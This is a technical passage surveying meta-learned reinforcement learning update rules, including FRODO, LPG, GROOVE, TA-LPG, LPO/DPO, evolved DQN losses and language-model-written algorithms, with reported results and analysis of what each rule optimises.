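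Xu and colleagues did not run a separate small experiment on off-policy learning, which is learning from data that an older policy collected. They addressed it in the Atari agent by giving the target network the probability of each action under both the old policy and the current one, the same two probabilities that IMPALA's V-trace correction uses. They did not compare this agent with one that lacked these inputs, so it is not clear how much of a correction the network learned.

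### Sixteen billion frames of Atari

FRODO and IMPALA each trained on all 57 Atari games for 16 billion frames per game, 80 times the budget of the self-tuning agents. FRODO learned more slowly at first, but its median score later overtook IMPALA's and finished clearly higher. FRODO's advantage therefore depends on a long run, though Xu and colleagues do not state the frame count at which it overtook IMPALA.

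In tests on eight games, with 4 billion frames and three runs per game, the method depended heavily on the researchers' choices. Without the consistency loss, scores were much lower and less stable. Setting its weight to 0.1 raised them dramatically, but a weight of 1 was too strong. A network that output the whole loss instead of a target did poorly on every game. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learned loss can push predictions away from any sensible value, whereas a learned target at least gives them something to move towards. An agent that learns within a single lifetime cannot start again if it diverges.

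The paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2020) noted that it lacked scores for individual games and a comparison with meta-gradient agents that tune only hyperparameters. One thought the improvement over IMPALA was slight for such a complex method. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) accepted that the improvement was clear but asked why the learned update performed better. In the final version, Xu and colleagues suggest that the objective adapts to each stage of learning. They did not test this explanation, for example by freezing the target network partway through training.

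They did measure how far the learned targets were from the V-trace targets in the outer loss. The distance varied by orders of magnitude between games and over time, and the two stayed close throughout only in Pong. This shows that the network was not simply copying V-trace, but it doesn't show what the network computed instead, since a target that exaggerated every return, as in the second room, would also be far from V-trace.

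### How much an observer can read

The equation that a discovered GVF's prediction should satisfy is known. Researchers can compute the cumulants from a recording of the agent's experience, compare the prediction with the cumulants that followed, and tell from the discount how far ahead the prediction extends. They still don't know which features of the observations the cumulant responds to, or why predicting it helps.

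FRODO's target has no defining equation of this kind, so it can't be compared with any event in the recording. The consistency loss ties it loosely to reward, and the standard outer loss constrains only its effect on the agent. DiscoRL goes further by having agents output vectors of predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance.

A badly chosen output also affects the agent's behavior more directly in FRODO than in the method that learns GVF questions. A useless GVF question may waste the encoder's capacity or distort its features, but the ordinary return still determines which actions the agent reinforces. In FRODO, the learned target determines this. If the target is too high after a bad action, the next update makes that action more likely, and the outer loop can correct the target only after the agent has learned from it.

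## The Learned Policy Gradient, a whole update rule from toy problems

FRODO learned its target during a single agent's lifetime, so it didn't produce a rule for training other agents. Other researchers learned losses over many lifetimes, froze them, and used them to train new agents on new tasks. Their early methods kept much of hand-made reinforcement learning. The Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) of 2020 kept less, because its outer loop also determined what the agent predicts.

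### Two earlier learned losses

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, used evolution strategies to learn a loss for training simulated robots. The loss network takes in the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps and is scored by the final return of agents trained with it from scratch. To start the search, the researchers mixed in a hand-made policy-gradient loss and reduced its weight to zero over the first 500 of 5,000 outer steps. On several tasks the finished loss did not take reward as an input, yet agents learned faster with it than with PPO. The outer loop had built the goal of those tasks into the loss, so the same loss couldn't teach a task with a different goal. Transfer was possible when the goal was an input. A loss evolved on a four-legged robot with goals only to its right also trained new robots to reach goals to the left, whereas recurrent RL² agents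 still walked right. But the loss also took the robot's measurements and actions as inputs, which tied it to one kind of body. When agents trained for longer than the 128 updates a loss was evolved for, their performance declined and eventually collapsed. Starting some of the agents used to evolve the loss from partly trained policies fixed this.

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, wanted a loss that could train different robots. Their method, MetaGenRL, learns only the policy's loss and uses ordinary temporal-difference learning to train a critic, which predicts the return for each state and action. The outer loop adjusts the loss so that one policy update raises the critic's estimate. The loss also takes the critic's value estimates as inputs, and new agents made no meaningful progress without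 them. After training on a lunar lander and a running robot called HalfCheetah, the loss brought new agents to an average return of 2,363 on Hopper, a one-legged robot that was not in the training set. PPO reached 1,894, and the hand-made method from which MetaGenRL takes its critic reached 2,718. With the same two training tasks, RL² scored 5 on Hopper and an evolved loss scored 8. But a MetaGenRL loss trained on HalfCheetah and Hopper scored only 18 on the lander, where PPO scored 187.

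### How LPG updates an agent

In MetaGenRL, people still decided that the agent should predict the return. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) leaves that choice to the outer loop as well. For each state s, an LPG agent outputs a policy and a prediction vector y(s) of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and have no preassigned meaning.

The update rule is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Like FRODO's target network, it processes a stretch of experience backwards. For every step it receives:

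- the reward r, and a flag that marks the end of an episode
- the discount factor γ
- π(a|s), the probability the policy gave to the action it took
- the prediction vectors for the current state and the next one, each of which a small network first reduces to a single number

The LSTM has two outputs. One is a number, π̂, which determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage the action. The other is a vector, ŷ, which serves as the target for the agent's prediction. The agent's parameters then change in the direction

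Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇θ log π(a|s) − α_y ∇θ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

where α_y weights the prediction update. If π̂ were G − V(s), the first term would be the ordinary policy gradient. The second term moves the prediction vector towards its target.

At the start of the search, y(s) has no effect on behaviour. Suppose the robot in the three rooms updates after walking from the first room to the second. It has received no reward yet, so only its prediction for the second room could indicate that walking was a good choice. In an actor-critic agent, that prediction is a value of 3. LPG needs both a target that changes the second room's vector when the robot collects the 3 and a π̂ that responds to this change when the robot next enters the room. Neither is useful without the other, which makes the search difficult. Agents often needed such predictions in training, because they updated every 20 steps and most episodes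 lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps.

### The outer objective and the toy environments

The stated outer objective is the expected return G of the agent at the end of its lifetime, averaged over environments and starting parameters. In practice, Oh and colleagues added four regularisers, terms that stabilise the search. The outer loop follows

E[∇η log π_N(a|s) G + β₀∇ηH(π_N) + β₁∇ηH(y_N) − β₂∇η‖π̂‖² − β₃∇η‖ŷ‖²]

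where π_N and y_N are the agent's outputs after N updates and H is entropy. The first two regularisers favour rules that keep the policy and the predictions from becoming too certain. The last two favour small outputs, which prevents violent updates. Because these terms train the rule instead of the agent, the finished rule retains the tendencies they favour. Two rules that produce equal returns can therefore have different outer scores.

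Truncation changes the objective further, as in earlier methods. The outer loop differentiated through only five updates at a time, while a lifetime contained roughly 800 to 23,000, depending on the environment. The outer loop also relied on a hand-made algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), whose value function reduced noise in the meta-gradient. The learned rule had no access to that value function.

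The training environments come in three families, each with five variants. In the tabular grid worlds, agents collect objects worth +1 or −1, which can end the episode or reappear with some probability. The objects' positions stay fixed for a lifetime, so an agent can keep a separate policy and prediction for every state in a table. In the random grid worlds, the objects' positions change every episode, so agents need small neural networks. In the delayed chains, the first of several two-way choices determines whether the episode ends with +1 or −1, up to 50 steps later. Some chains add random rewards along the way, unrelated to the agent's choices.

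These environments need different learning rates. A rate that is too high for one environment and too low for another gives the outer loop contradictory signals about how large π̂ should be. Oh and colleagues therefore ran a separate search during discovery to choose a learning rate and an α_y for each environment. When the finished rule trains an agent in a new environment, a person has to choose both values.

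Discovery used 960 simultaneous lifetimes and about 10 billion environment steps. The resulting rule, LPG, beat A2C on most of the training environments, even though the outer loop used A2C. A variant called LPG-V, which learned only π̂ and used an ordinary value function for its predictions, did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. Oh and colleagues conclude that learning what to predict was the main source of the gain.

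### What the prediction vector encodes

To examine the predictions, Oh and colleagues fixed a near-optimal policy in a new grid world and let LPG update only the prediction vectors. Some of the 30 numbers in each vector became large near objects with positive rewards, and the high values spread to neighbouring squares much as true values do. This looks like bootstrapping, although 20 steps of experience are enough to carry reward information across such a grid without it. The length of the training episodes is stronger evidence, because when a reward arrives hundreds of steps after an action, a rule that updates every 20 steps can connect the two only through the agent's predictions.

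The researchers then measured how much information the vectors y contain about true values. They ran LPG with a discount of 0.995 on many grid worlds and trained a small network to predict the true values from y. On new grid worlds, its predictions were almost as accurate as those made from a conventional value function trained for the same discount. The vectors also contained enough information to predict the values for lower discounts, down to 0.9, but the conventional value function did not.

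A vector of 30 numbers can hold both the value of a reward and its delay, but a single number can't. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 2.7 now and a reward of 3 one step later have the same value. With a discount of 0.3, the first is still worth 2.7 but the second is worth only 0.9, so an agent needs to know the delay as well as the value.

But the vectors may contain information that the rule doesn't use. The small network at LPG's input reduces each vector to one number, and the LSTM has no other access to it. The decoding experiment therefore shows that values for several discounts are present in the predictions, not that LPG uses them separately to choose its updates.

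A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper raised a related objection, arguing that with so few inputs the predictions were almost bound to become something like a value function, so the outer loop had only rediscovered an old idea. The reviewer also suspected that LPG-V might have done badly because the researchers had tuned it less carefully. The first objection is persuasive about what y means, because reward is the main thing LPG learns about an environment and every analysis in the paper compares y with future reward. But the outer loop still had to find the targets and a way to use them, since the researchers had supplied neither.

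Temporal-difference learning provably converges to the expected return when the agent keeps a separate prediction for each state. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle forever. But in 128 grid worlds, pairs of randomly initialised predictions converged to almost the same values, so LPG's targets seem to define a stable quantity, though one without an established name.

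The search for this quantity was fragile. Oh and colleagues removed four parts of the method in turn: the constraint that the 30 numbers add up to 1, the entropy term for the predictions, the penalties on large outputs, and the separate learning rates. Each removal hurt performance and tended to make training very unstable. LPG-V trained stably without any regularisers but produced a worse rule.

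### From toy problems to Atari

Oh and colleagues froze the rule and used it to train new agents on 57 Atari games, although its discovery had involved no images or large neural networks. The agents exceeded human performance on 14 games. Overall, they performed worse than A2C and much worse than the best hand-made methods, although they beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham. They learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge.

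The Atari results depended partly on Atari data and human design, not only on toy problems. The researchers chose the rule and its settings based on performance on two of the 57 games, Breakout and Boxing. They also added a hand-designed component for Atari, a learned baseline that predicts π̂ for each state and is subtracted from π̂, which slightly improved the results. Neither choice could make a useless rule work on dozens of games.

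Transfer improved as the researchers added training environments, and the delayed chains helped especially. This suggested that a small set of well-chosen problems might be enough to produce a general rule. But the researchers compared only three training sets, which differed in both the number and kind of environments, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

Goldie and colleagues later retested LPG by moving it from grid worlds to MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They also distilled the rule, training a second network to reproduce its outputs on artificial inputs. The copy transferred better than the original on average, though with wide margins of error. They did not ask a language model to write a replacement for LPG, because their method for doing so starts from a hand-made algorithm and no known algorithm has a counterpart to LPG's prediction vector.

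### Why the rule can transfer at all

LPG receives the probability of the chosen action, but not the agent's observations or whether the action was "walk" or "take the coin". Swapping the two buttons in the three-room example wouldn't change how LPG responds to the same experience. The same frozen network can therefore train a table with 18 actions or an image-processing network with a different number of actions.

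*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* describes this property in terms of three symmetries. Backpropagation applies the same update formula to every weight in the agent, works for networks of any size, and treats all inputs and outputs alike, whatever their order. A learned loss preserves the third symmetry only if relabelling the actions relabels its gradient in the same way and changes nothing else. LPG meets this condition by using only the chosen action's probability. MetaGenRL meets it by processing every component of an action with the same weights and then averaging.

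Suppose that in every training task the first of two slot machines pays much more than the second. A recurrent agent such as RL² learns to choose the first machine immediately, regardless of reward, and it will keep doing so when the second machine pays more. A symmetric rule can distinguish the machines only by what they pay, so it has to learn from reward in each new lifetime. The recurrent agent does better on the original tasks because it spends no time exploring.

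To test the idea, the researchers built a recurrent agent with the same symmetries but without backpropagation. They replaced each weight of an ordinary network with a small recurrent network, all sharing one set of parameters. When the researchers shuffled the observations and actions in three classic control problems, this agent still learned, while a standard recurrent agent failed. In a grid world where hearts gave +1 and traps −1, they swapped the two rewards after discovery. The standard agent kept collecting hearts and lost points, but the symmetric agent adapted to the new rewards. This flexibility had a drawback in the original grid world, where the symmetric agent started each lifetime near zero reward while the standard agent collected hearts from the beginning.

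The symmetric agent also transferred from a grid world to balancing a pole, but the standard agent did not. Because the symmetric agent had no backpropagation, the results suggest that the symmetries help with transfer. In LPG, these symmetries come partly from a human-designed component. Kirsch (2025) points out in *Automating AI Research* that LPG and MetaGenRL both rely on backpropagation, which the outer loop cannot change.

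Symmetry lets a rule run in a new environment, but it doesn't ensure that the rule will learn well there. LPG can still depend on the size of the rewards, the length of the episodes or the speed at which agents learned during discovery. Withholding observations also makes it harder for a rule to reward an agent for finding something new. Kirsch and colleagues suggest giving learned losses access to the environment so that they could express more complex forms of curiosity, but this would bring back some of the risk of memorising the training tasks.

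### GROOVE and the choice of training levels

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, separated the effects of the number and kind of training levels, which the original Atari experiment had mixed together. They trained LPG on different numbers of randomly generated grid-world levels and tested it on MinAtar. Training on more levels improved transfer, but five levels designed by Oh and colleagues produced better transfer than 64 random ones.

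Few random levels are informative. A long maze, for example, requires sustained exploration, but random wall placement rarely produces one. Jackson and colleagues therefore looked for levels on which the rule had the most room to improve. The ideal measure would be regret, the gap between the return of the best possible rule and that of the current one, but nobody can compute the best possible rule. They used A2C as a stand-in and defined the algorithmic regret of a level φ as

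AR(φ) = V_φ(A2C) − V_φ(η)

where V_φ is the final return of an agent trained on that level. If A2C reaches 0.9 and the learned rule 0.3, the regret is 0.6. If walls block every object, both score 0 and the regret is 0, and it is also 0 on an easy level where both reach 0.9. The measure thus avoids impossible levels, which a search for low returns alone would favour.

The GROOVE method trains LPG as before but keeps a store of up to 4,000 high-regret levels. Each new lifetime has an even chance of using a stored level or a random one. On unseen grid worlds, GROOVE mainly improved the worst results. LPG scored below 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE, while the two performed similarly on their best levels.

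On Atari, GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 games and lower on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. Both used the same network and outer loop, so the comparison isolates the choice of training levels. But the LPG in this test had trained only on random grid worlds, without the delayed chains that had helped the original, so it was not the strongest version of LPG. Both scored well below the best hand-made algorithms. On four games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, GROOVE scored higher on two, lower on one and the same on one. The researchers chose these games because A2C could learn them.

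Replacing A2C with the optimal policy in the regret formula made transfer worse, even though the optimal policy gives the true maximum return. An optimal policy needs no training time, so this version probably favours levels that no algorithm could learn within a lifetime. Using PPO in the formula was also less effective than using A2C. Jackson and colleagues found that PPO did worse than A2C on grid worlds. They also note that LPG's update can represent A2C but not PPO, so LPG should be able to learn a level that A2C can learn.

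A hand-designed algorithm thus helps determine what GROOVE learns. The outer loop still increases return, but mostly on levels where A2C has an advantage. A level that A2C cannot solve gets a low regret even if some undiscovered rule could solve it, so GROOVE will train on it only by chance.

The researchers' faster software cut the time needed to discover an update rule to three hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 24 hours on 16 cores of Google's specialised hardware for the original LPG. Small laboratories could now repeat the experiments. DiscoRL, LPG's large-scale successor, instead used far more computation and trained directly on Atari games.

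### Rules that depend on the time remaining

LPG gives the same update for the same experience whether the agent has just started training or is about to finish. A person would usually want more exploration at the start and less at the end. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* gives LPG two more inputs, the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed (n/N) and the logarithm of its total length (log N). The researchers trained this version, TA-LPG, with evolution strategies and scored it by the agent's return at the end of its lifetime.

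Different levels have different reward scales, which would add noise to the search. The researchers therefore tested rules in pairs on the same level, with opposite perturbations to each rule, and recorded only which did better. They trained the ordinary LPG in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the two new inputs.

On new grid worlds, TA-LPG had a higher final return than LPG for every length of training. On a level with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. On one with frequent rewards, it kept improving after LPG had levelled off. Adding a hand-made learning-rate schedule to LPG made no significant difference, so TA-LPG's advantage did not come merely from smaller steps late in training.

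The policies' entropy helps explain the gain. Ordinary LPG reduced entropy at the same rate whatever the length of the lifetime, so a rule that explored long enough for a long lifetime would spend too much of a short one exploring. TA-LPG reduced entropy more slowly in longer lifetimes, and entropy reached a similar minimum by the end of all but the shortest lifetimes.

The researchers also trained TA-LPG with truncated meta-gradients, as in the original LPG. This version had the same information about time but scored lower for every length of training. The size of its updates changed during training but followed nearly the same schedule for short and long lifetimes. The short-horizon bias of truncated meta-gradients probably explains this.

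The same paper applies the idea to LPO, a learned variant of PPO, and examines the resulting loss. Early in training, the loss tends to raise the probability of whatever action the agent has tried, which keeps the policy random and encourages exploration. By the end, it tends to lower that probability, which discourages randomness. An accurate description of the rule's inner objective therefore has to specify the stage of training. Although the rule was trained on a single small game, it outperformed both LPO and PPO across the other MinAtar games and a set of simulated robots, often overtaking PPO only near the end of training.

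## Discovered rules that can be written as formulas or code

LPG's update rule is a recurrent network with roughly 200,000 parameters, and researchers had to study the agents it trained to infer what it computes. Other searches have produced rules short enough to write out. A reader can differentiate these rules, check them against a theorem and work out what they favour before any agent trains with them. LPO, the learned variant of PPO, is the clearest example, because its discoverers replaced its network with a two-line formula.

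### How PPO limits its updates

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that collected the batch, so the estimates of which actions were good become less reliable. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be its advantage, the amount by which its return exceeds the average for that state. PPO maximises the average of

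min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2.

For the half-and-half robot in the three rooms, walking has a positive advantage and the coin has a negative one. Once the probability of walking has risen from 50% to 60%, ρ is 1.2 and a further rise adds nothing to the objective. Likewise, PPO stops lowering the probability of the coin at 40%. If a step overshoots either limit, the clipped term doesn't move the policy back.

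### Drift functions and what they guarantee

Mirror learning, a theoretical framework from 2022, treats PPO as one member of a large family. Every algorithm in the family picks the new policy that maximises

E[A] − D

E[A] is the average advantage, measured under the old policy, of the actions the new policy would take. D is the drift function, a penalty for changing the policy. PPO's drift function is the average, over the old policy's actions, of

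ReLU([ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] · A)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For an action with A = 1 and ρ = 1.4, the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the gain from going past 1.2.

A valid drift function is never negative, and its value and gradient are both zero when the policy hasn't changed. With such a function, the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible return.

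The conditions work because keeping the old policy always scores zero. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero, and so is the penalty. The best new policy must therefore score at least zero, and since the penalty can't be negative, that policy's average advantage can't be negative either. The zero gradient keeps the penalty from preventing improvement, because for a small enough change the penalty is negligible next to the gain from favouring a better action.

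The theorem assumes exact advantages and a full maximisation at every update, but real agents estimate advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps. It also applies equally to every valid drift function, so it doesn't help identify one that leads to fast learning. An outer loop can help make that choice.

### Evolving a drift function

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) represents the drift function with a neural network that has 128 hidden units. Its eight inputs combine A with 1 − ρ and log ρ, and all of them are zero when ρ = 1. The network has no bias terms, so its output is zero there too. The last layer subtracts a millionth and applies ReLU, which keeps the penalty from going negative and makes it exactly flat around ρ = 1. The conditions therefore hold for any weights the outer loop chooses.

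The outer objective was the agent's return at the end of its lifetime. Evolution strategies tested 32 candidates in each of 672 generations, or about 21,500 lifetimes of 30 million steps each. Every lifetime used the same task, controlling the four-legged robot Ant in the fast simulator Brax. The search took two days on four GPUs.

The search for LPO started close to PPO because Lu and colleagues added PPO's own penalty to the network's output, so a network that output zero would have reproduced PPO. The search found a network that did better than this, which suggests that PPO's penalty was not the best available for this task. The starting point mattered a great deal. A version called LPO-Zero started from scratch and ran on 350 accelerators for two days, but performed far worse than LPO. It did rediscover a form of clipping, though only for actions with a negative advantage.

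Because the drift function depends only on ρ and A, the researchers could plot all of its behaviour with ρ on one axis and A on the other. PPO stops lowering the probability of a bad action at 1 − ε. Below roughly the same point, LPO raises the probability again, so the agent keeps trying actions that currently look poor. For good actions, LPO gradually weakens the incentive to raise their probability instead of cutting it off. It eventually stops favouring actions with the most extreme advantages, which may be errors in the value function.

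Both features keep the policy more random. On Ant, the policy's entropy stayed well above PPO's, although the objective had no entropy bonus. The outer loop scored only the return at the end of the lifetime, so it presumably favoured exploration because exploration raised that return.

### The formula

The researchers then wrote down a drift function with the same two features and called the result Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO. (Direct Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for training language models on human preferences, has the same abbreviation.) The penalty for each action is

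f(ρ, A) = ReLU((ρ − 1)A − α tanh((ρ − 1)A/α)) if A ≥ 0

f(ρ, A) = ReLU(A log ρ − β tanh(A log ρ/β)) if A < 0

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. A few lines of calculus confirm that it meets the drift conditions.

For a good action that has become more likely, DPO's objective ρA − f simplifies to A + α tanh((ρ − 1)A/α). With A = 1, its slope at ρ = 1.2 is still 99% of its initial value, whereas PPO's drops to zero. At ρ = 2, the slope is 0.79 for A = 1 but only 0.28 for A = 4, so once both probabilities have doubled, the action that looks four times as good gets the weaker push. DPO therefore keeps reinforcing moderately good actions after PPO stops, but its push weakens sooner for actions that look exceptionally good.

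For a bad action with A = −1, the push reverses at about ρ = 0.56. If the coin had that advantage, the robot's probability of taking it would settle near 28% instead of stopping at PPO's 40%. With A = −4, the push reverses at about ρ = 0.80, so the worse an action looks, the less its probability falls before the push reverses.

Lu and colleagues tested LPO and DPO on eight Brax tasks, only one of which had been used in the search. Over ten runs, both beat PPO on most of the tasks, using settings that people had originally chosen for PPO. They also beat PPO on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. DPO matched LPO, so replacing the network with a formula did not measurably reduce performance. Lu and colleagues warn that the rule may be fitted to details of Brax's PPO code, which is designed to run fast rather than to learn from little data.

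This success depended on an early decision to limit the network's inputs. Lu and colleagues considered adding others, such as training progress, but noted that many inputs would make the result hard to analyse.

### Searching over loss formulas

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, people wrote the formula after the search. A search can also work on formulas directly. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for alternatives to the loss of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. DQN minimises δ², where

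δ = Q(s, a) − Y and Y = r + γ max Q_targ(s′, a′)

Q_targ is an older copy of the network, which stays fixed between occasional refreshes.

The search represents a loss as a graph of up to 20 operations, such as addition, maximum and logarithm, applied to rewards, predictions and constants. Each node has a type, so any valid graph can run in any environment with a fixed set of actions. In each cycle, the search picks 25 losses at random from a population of 300, copies the best one, changes one node in the copy, and discards the oldest member of the population. Each loss is scored by the agent's average return over all of training, which favors fast learning as well as a good final policy.

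Scoring a loss requires a training run, so the researchers looked for ways to skip some runs. About 70% of new graphs computed the same function as an earlier one. Of the rest, 40% failed at CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, and were not tested further. A search still needed 300 processors for three days to evaluate about 20,000 losses.

The search started from random graphs and rediscovered the temporal-difference loss δ² when the training tasks were CartPole and a lunar lander. With CartPole alone, it found the same loss without the discount factor γ. Both losses reached the maximum score on their own training tasks, so the difference was not visible in the outer score. In a task where an agent can collect reward forever, predictions without a discount could grow without limit. A reader can see this risk in the formula but would find it hard to detect in a network's weights.

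### What DQNReg and DQNClipped optimise

Starting from DQN instead of random graphs raised the final training score by 40% and led to two losses that the researchers examined closely:

DQNReg: δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

DQNClipped: max[Q(s, a), δ² + Y] + max[δ, γ(max Q_targ(s′, a′))²]

DQN tends to overestimate returns because taking a maximum over noisy predictions favours those that are too high. Co-Reyes and colleagues interpret both losses, DQNReg and DQNClipped, as corrections for this. DQNReg always pushes predictions down a little. DQNClipped does so mainly early in training, and later the ordinary squared error applies about 95% of the time.

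The formulas allow a more precise reading. Suppose the agent keeps a separate prediction for each state and action. For a fixed target, DQNReg's loss is smallest at Q = Y − 0.05, so the final predictions satisfy

Q(s, a) = (r − 0.05) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is ordinary Q-learning for a task with a penalty of 0.05 per step. DQNReg therefore changes the inner objective as well as correcting an error. The penalty can help in a maze, where it favours short routes and makes untried actions look better than tried ones. This may be one reason DQNReg solved some grid worlds in which the other methods received no reward, although Co-Reyes and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

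The same penalty could do harm in other environments. One of the grid worlds used in the search has a goal worth 1 and lava that ends the episode with a reward of zero. With a discount of 0.99, an agent next to the lava would predict a higher return from stepping into it than from walking to a goal 20 or more steps away. The grid was only five squares wide, so the search would not have selected against this behavior.

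DQNClipped doesn't have this bias in a deterministic environment, because its loss is smallest at Q = Y. The measurements match both calculations. DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true values, while DQNClipped's slowly approached them from below.

DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version of it on almost all the control tasks and grid worlds. It also scored higher on the four Atari games reported, including Road Runner (65,516 against 39,544). The Atari results are weaker evidence because they use the best snapshot from training and baseline scores from earlier papers.

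Co-Reyes and Miao (2021) write in a blog post that the search consistently finds the two losses when it starts from DQN. But in the paper's repeat test, only four of ten runs reached the maximum score. Two of those found DQNReg, and the other two found formulas that were harder to interpret.

Formulas with nearly equal outer scores can define different objectives. In the search that found DQNReg, it scored 3.907 and the loss δ² − (0.1Q − Y)² scored 3.898, compared with 2.28 for plain DQN. The second loss has its minimum at Q = 0.91Y, which amounts to shrinking all rewards and the discount by 9%. An agent trained with it would have a shorter horizon instead of the cost per step that DQNReg adds.

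### Comparing ways to find a rule

Goldie and colleagues compared several methods for discovering the same kinds of rule. They evolved neural networks, then distilled each one into another network of the same size or half the width. They also used symbolic distillation, in which an evolutionary search looks for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs, and had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write rules as code. This last method builds on DiscoPOP, a 2024 system in which a language model starts from a hand-made algorithm and repeatedly proposes new ones, given the scores of its earlier attempts. This approach typically tests only tens of candidates.

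Besides LPO and LPG, they studied learned optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter changes. One receives only the parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. Another, OPEN, receives about 20 inputs, which also include training progress, layer depth and neuron activity. For LPO and the optimisers, they ran discovery on either Ant or four MinAtar games, and added other robots, CartPole and a survival game called Craftax for testing. For LPG, they used the move from grid worlds to MinAtar described earlier.

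For LPO, the language model's rules did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones. Symbolic distillation performed about as well as the network it copied. For the simple optimiser, the language model's rules did best on both the training tasks and new ones.

For OPEN, by contrast, both approaches failed badly, because the formulas found by distillation were almost constant and the language model couldn't make good use of the extra inputs. The language model got better results on new tasks with a recurrent version of OPEN, but its rule was very close to Adam, a standard optimiser, and used a learning rate tuned for each test environment.

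The table gives the researchers' overall assessments. They judged interpretability subjectively, and rated formulas lower because the many fitted constants make it hard to see what the formulas do.

| Method | Experience needed | Discovery time | Interpretability | Handling of many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved network | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Copy of the same size | None extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
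| Smaller copy | None extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language model | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

Making rules readable thus reduced performance only slightly for rules with a few well-understood inputs, but greatly for OPEN. Symbolic distillation alone rarely improved transfer, although earlier work had suggested that formulas should generalise better than networks. The language model's LPO rules probably transferred well because they stayed close to PPO, which people had already shown to work widely. Each method had only one discovery run per rule and training set, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

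### Checking the printed rules

Goldie and colleagues printed the discovered code, which makes it possible to test their rules against the drift conditions. The language model's rule from the MinAtar games has the penalty

max(0, A · [x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)]), with x = log ρ/ε

The bracket is never negative, so when A is negative, the product can't be positive and the penalty is always zero. For good actions, the incentive to raise their probability stops near ρ = 1.19, much as in PPO, but for bad actions, nothing limits how far one update can lower their probability. The rule still meets all of mirror learning's conditions, so checking them doesn't reveal the missing limit.

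The rule the language model wrote for Ant does nearly the opposite. It penalises the square of any change in log ρ beyond ε. With ε = 0.2, the penalty never outweighs the gain from a good action, so the incentive to make that action more likely weakens but never disappears. For bad actions, the incentive to make them less likely reverses below about ρ = 0.6, much as in DPO. Goldie and colleagues describe both rules as similar to PPO, which is fair as a description of their form, but the rules treat bad actions very differently.

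The formula distilled from the MinAtar network violates a condition of the theorem. The penalty should be flat at ρ = 1, but its slope there is about 0.57A for moderate advantages. The researchers had restricted the formula to log ρ and ρ − 1 to make valid rules more likely, but fitting it closely to a valid network did not preserve that condition.

### Whole training procedures written by language models

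*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) gave the language model much more freedom, letting it rewrite the loss and add other networks while the policy network and its optimiser stayed fixed. The model either rewrote one major part of a rule or combined two rules. To encourage new ideas, the instructions banned actor-critic methods, bootstrapping and temporal-difference errors.

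Each candidate rule trained agents on five tasks with five random seeds, and its score was the average of the best returns reached at any point in training. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a run of ten generations took over twelve days. Rules written by GPT-5.2 reached 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude 4.5 Opus, and the researchers analysed only the GPT-5.2 rules.

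The two best rules both learn a model of the environment. CG-FPD uses its model to imagine short sequences of actions, refines the most promising ones, and trains the policy to copy their first action. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy by differentiating through imagined experience. Its main loss is

−G − λC + regularisers

where G is a short-horizon score based on predicted reward and C measures how strongly the agent's actions affect that score. The researchers describe C as a controllability term that gives the agent something to learn from when reward is rare.

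The code therefore makes it explicit that the inner objective rewards influence, which is not part of the outer objective. The formula also shows a possible side effect, because C is large wherever a small change in action makes a big difference, including places where a small mistake has serious consequences. Limits on the term reduce this risk, but the reported ablations don't isolate its effect.

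The table compares the two rules with PPO and a second algorithm, which is DQN for the first three tasks and soft actor-critic (SAC) for the rest. Higher values are better for every task. Both rules and PPO also reached the maximum on two easy balancing tasks.

| Task | Used in the search | PPO | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Yes | 246.6 | 250.1 | 241.2 | 260.6 |
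| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 | −147.8 | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −63.5 | −61.9 | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Reacher | No | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

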